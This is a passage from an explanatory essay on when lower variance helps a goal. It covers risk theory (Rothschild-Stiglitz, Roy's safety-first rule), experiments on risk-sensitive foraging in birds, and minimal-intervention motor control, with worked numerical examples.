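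A defender could answer that the principle counts the agent's own actions, and a corpse performs none. This answer works for the version that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested, which gives no weight to variety in states. But the general principle can give that variety weight, and then a sufficiently detailed model of decay could make dying score higher than living. Kiefer's point also applies to this defence, because someone has to decide which changes count as the agent's actions, and he argues that this division gives the agent its "survival instinct".

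## When does lower variance serve the goal?

Low variance helped the simulated agents that settled beside a single food source, because they only had to stay alive. For other goals, whether lower variance helps depends on how much losses matter compared with gains, whether the average result is already good enough, and which quantity varies.

### When losses cost more than gains are worth

An extra tonne of grain helps a family with an empty barn much more than one whose barn is nearly full. A utility function is concave if each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. Losing a tonne then does at least as much harm as gaining one does good, so a gamble with an average gain of zero can't raise expected utility.

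Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, turn this into a general theorem. Take any uncertain outcome X and add noise Z that averages zero whatever value X has. The result, Y = X + Z, has the same mean as X but is more spread out. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is never higher than the function's value at the average, so for each value of X

E[u(X + Z) | X] ≤ u(X)

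Averaging both sides over X gives E[u(Y)] ≤ E[u(X)]. Nobody with a concave utility prefers Y, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a distribution to its tails without changing the mean. Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that making a series of these spreads is equivalent to adding noise of this kind. (Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, gives a simpler way to construct the series for basic lotteries.)

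Variance comes in when we replace u with a curve that is easier to average. For an outcome W near its mean μ,

u(W) ≈ u(μ) + u′(μ)(W − μ) + ½u″(μ)(W − μ)²

The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

E[u(W)] ≈ u(μ) + ½u″(μ) Var(W)

For a concave utility, the second derivative u″ is never positive, so lower variance looks better under the formula. The formula works well when W stays close to its mean, but it can give the wrong answer even for a simple choice. The example below compares two crops for a family whose utility is the square root of its harvest.

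| Crop | Harvest in tonnes | Mean | Variance | Approximate expected utility | Exact expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 90% of years, otherwise 0 | 9 | 9 | 2.96 | 2.85 |
| B | 8 in 95% of years, otherwise 28 | 9 | 19 | 2.91 | 2.95 |

The approximation favours crop A because its variance is less than half of crop B's. But crop B is better for this family, because crop A sometimes leaves them with nothing, while nearly all of crop B's variance comes from occasional bumper harvests. Adding the next term, which depends on skew, corrects the ranking.

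A neighbour whose barn holds only 10 tonnes would choose crop A, which provides 9 usable tonnes on average, against 8.1 from crop B. The neighbour's utility is also concave, so equal means and concavity don't determine the choice. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that one of two distributions with the same mean is riskier for everyone with a concave utility only if its average shortfall below every possible level is at least as large as the other's. Crop A has the larger average shortfall below 8 tonnes (0.8 against 0), but crop B has the larger one below 10 tonnes (1.9 against 1), so neither crop is a spread of the other.

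Rothschild and Stiglitz also show that variance is guaranteed to rank options with equal means correctly only if utility is quadratic, which is when the approximation is exact. But a concave quadratic eventually slopes downwards, so it treats very large gains as harmful, as the mean-variance criterion does.

The economist James Tobin suggested restricting the distributions instead of the utility. This works if they all come from shifting and stretching one basic shape, as normal distributions do, because stretching a distribution around a fixed mean is a mean-preserving spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that it isn't enough for two numbers to describe each distribution, by constructing a family of that kind in which some risk-averse people gain from higher variance.

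The theorem also holds the mean fixed, but in practice reducing variance often lowers the mean. The family with the square-root utility would exchange crop A for a guaranteed harvest of 8.1 tonnes, so it would give up at most 0.9 tonnes a year for certainty. A controller that minimized only variance would choose a guaranteed harvest of zero over any variable one. If utility is convex instead of concave, Jensen's inequality reverses and spread helps, much as it does when only the best of many attempts counts.

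### Clearing a threshold

Some goals are all-or-nothing, such as passing an exam or having enough money to pay a debt. The approximation doesn't help with these goals because utility is constant above and below the threshold, so u″ is zero in both regions.

Suppose success means reaching at least T, and the result is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write the result as μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal variable. The result reaches T when ε is at least (T − μ)/σ. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the probability of success is

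Φ((μ − T)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Reducing σ moves the fraction further from zero, in whichever direction it already lies. Lower spread therefore raises the chance of success if the mean is above T and reduces it if the mean is below. With T = 100, the chances are as follows.

| Standard deviation | Mean 110 | Mean 100 | Mean 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
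| 40 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

If a controller with a mean of 90 removes all its variance, it fails every time because 90 is too low. The paper mill benefited from steadiness because it aimed above the minimum weight its customers would accept.

When options differ in both mean and spread, the best one has the highest (μ − T)/σ. A. D. Roy proposed this rule in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952) for investors who mainly want to avoid disaster. With T = 100, an investor should accept a fall in the mean from 110 to 105 if it also cuts the standard deviation from 20 to 5, because the chance of success rises from 69% to 84%. If the mean fell to 102 instead, the chance would be only 66%, so the change would not be worth making.

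The formula depends on outcomes being normally distributed. If the farming family needs 8 tonnes to get through the winter, crop B always provides enough, while crop A falls short one year in ten. Both crops have mean yields above 8 tonnes, but crop B is safer despite its higher variance.

### Birds choosing between steady and variable food

A small bird in winter has to store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. In *The Logic of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences* (1981), David Stephens applied the threshold formula to a bird choosing between two food sources with the same average yield but different variances. If the bird has reserves x₀ and can feed at an average rate g for a time s, it expects to end the day with x₀ + gs. It should choose the steadier source if this total is more than it needs for the night, and the more variable one if the total is less. Biologists call this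 the energy budget rule. According to *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023), the rule still holds if the bird can switch sources during the day, as long as it updates its expected reserves before each choice.

Early experiments seemed to confirm the rule. After a first test on yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of North American sparrow, Caraco ran 84 experiments on four dark-eyed juncos, a related species (*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, 1981). In an aviary at 10°C with ten hours of light, each bird needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. It ate about 163 in the first hour and a half, which left 602 for the rest of the day. Caraco then withheld food for a few hours before feeding the bird at a controlled rate.

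In each experiment, one dish always held the same number of seeds. The other held one of two equally likely numbers with the same average, such as 1 or 5 seeds rather than 3 every time. The bird had 24 learning trials, with food at only one dish each time, and then 25 free choices. Caraco counted a preference if the bird chose the same dish at least 18 times.

| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Expected seeds by dusk (602 needed) | Preferred steady | No preference | Preferred variable |
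|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The two birds that took part in all three conditions went from mostly choosing the steady dish on a positive budget to mostly choosing the variable one on a negative budget.

The direction of the switch fits the rule very well, but the rule doesn't explain why the preferences were so strong. The variable dish never gave more than twice its average, so on the negative budget even a bird that won every gamble until dusk would have collected only 540 of the 602 seeds it needed. On the positive budget, a bird that always gambled on 0 or 10 seeds would have fallen short of 602 seeds less than once in 100,000 days. The choice of dish therefore made almost no difference to whether a bird met its budget as Caraco defined it. Perhaps the birds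 could have survived the night on fewer seeds, since 602 was the number that kept their weight constant. They may also have been following a rough habit that works better in the wild.

Later results were much less favourable. Houston and Rosenström cite a count by Kacelnik and El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. They also note that monkeys and people often leave the variable option after a bad result and stay with it after a good one. This conflicts with the rule, under which a bird that gambles and loses is even further below its threshold and so has no reason to stop gambling.

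Risk preferences also depend on how a gamble is presented. In one experiment, gorillas and orangutans had no preference for or against a gamble in which a single cup might or might not cover a reward. They preferred the gamble when the reward was under one of several cups, although the odds were the same.

Houston and Rosenström conclude that the field lacks a simple general account that fits the evidence. They add that some predictions may have failed because the experiments did not resemble the conditions in which the animals evolved. This seems fair, though it also makes the rule harder to test.

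A model with a single threshold at dusk is also too simple for most animals. A bird that must survive many nights benefits from reserves beyond tonight's minimum, because starting tomorrow with almost none is dangerous. Each extra unit of energy is worth less than the one before, so the bird's utility becomes more like the farming family's, and low reserves alone no longer imply that it should gamble.

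Reproduction can add a second threshold. Suppose survival is worth 5, or 7 if the animal has enough energy left to breed. Steady food that guarantees survival but never allows breeding is worth 5. Moderately variable food that guarantees survival and allows breeding half the time is worth 6. Highly variable food that leads to starvation half the time and allows breeding otherwise is worth 3.5. The best choice is therefore intermediate variance, which rufous hummingbirds preferred in an experiment by Hurly and Oseen.

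### Correcting only the errors that matter

Many systems also contain quantities that can vary without affecting the goal. For example, when a person points a torch along their forearm and moves the arm in a flat plane, the beam's direction depends on the sum of the shoulder and elbow angles. If the shoulder turns 3° too far and the elbow 3° too little, the beam is still on target.

Suppose the joints have independent errors e₁ and e₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the person can make one correction to each joint, u₁ and u₂. Larger muscle commands are noisier, so let each correction have a random error with a standard deviation of 20% of its size. For given joint errors, the expected squared error of the beam is then

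(e₁ + e₂ + u₁ + u₂)² + 0.04(u₁² + u₂²)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

u₁ = u₂ = −(e₁ + e₂)/2.04

Each joint corrects about half of the total error, even if only one joint caused it. If the errors cancel, neither joint moves. The table compares this with a controller designed to hold each joint at its own fixed angle.

| Controller | Variance of each joint | Variance of the beam |
|---|---|---|
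| No correction | 1 | 2 |
| Holds each joint steady | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Corrects only the sum | 0.52 | 0.04 |

Holding the joints steady greatly reduces their variance but doubles the beam's. The controller adds noise by correcting errors that would have cancelled out.

*A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) generalizes this idea. The principle is that an optimal movement controller corrects a deviation from its average path only if the deviation interferes with the task. To prove it, Todorov and Jordan let v be the expected cost from the current state onwards under optimal control, and call a deviation redundant if it leaves v unchanged. They show that the best command depends on the slope of v for a broad class of systems in which effort adds to the cost and noise grows with the command. If v is flat around the new state, a correction would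 not lower the expected cost, so the controller makes none.

The proof relies on an approximation for small deviations, so Todorov and Jordan also generated 100 random linear problems. They found that deviations that raised future costs more tended to receive stronger corrections. In another simulation, two moving points had to stop at the same place, wherever that was. They always stopped close together, but the place varied considerably between attempts.

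Human movements show a similar pattern. In the experiments for *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, also from 2002, people moved a hand through either 5 targets or 21. With 5 targets, the variance was lower at the targets and higher between them than with 21. Todorov and Jordan checked whether a controller that followed a fixed path could explain the difference. When fitted to the average movement in each condition, this controller predicted more variance everywhere in the faster condition, but not the pattern they observed.

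They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which eight people either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. The gap between the highest and lowest variance along the path, divided by the average variance, was 2.10 with targets and 1.43 with curves. This evidence is weaker because the average movements in the two tasks didn't match.

*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* (Diedrichsen, 2007) reports an experiment closer to the torch example. Ten people held a robotic handle in each hand. In one task, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, both hands moved a single cursor, which appeared at the average of their positions. On half the attempts, the robot pushed one hand sideways.

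With two cursors, only the pushed hand corrected its path, but with one cursor both hands did, starting about 190 milliseconds into the movement. Both hands still made corrections when Diedrichsen hid the cursor, so people weren't simply reacting to seeing it move off course.

When the robot didn't push, the correlation between the hands' final positions was −0.81 with one cursor and −0.22 with two. If both hands vary equally, the variance of their average position is about a tenth of either hand's variance at −0.81 and about two fifths at −0.22. Measuring each hand separately would not show this improvement.

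The cost function also has to give the task enough weight. Todorov and Jordan note that when they set the effort penalty too high in their simulations, the best strategy was not to move at all.

They also prove that penalizing departures from a planned path generally makes performance on the original task worse. Their proof is geometric, but a shorter argument covers variance penalties as well. Let J be the expected cost of the task and V the variance of any chosen quantity. Suppose policy a minimizes J + wV, and policy b minimizes J + w′V, where w′ is greater than w and neither weight is negative. Then

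J(a) + wV(a) ≤ J(b) + wV(b)

J(b) + w′V(b) ≤ J(a) + w′V(a)

Adding these and cancelling J gives (w′ − w)(V(b) − V(a)) ≤ 0, so b has no more variance than a. The first inequality then implies J(a) ≤ J(b). Increasing the penalty can therefore reduce the variance but not the expected cost of the task.

This argument assumes that the controller finds the best policy for whatever score it receives. A controller that is still learning may benefit from an extra reward for steadiness, just as a surprise reward helped the simulated robots learn to walk sooner.
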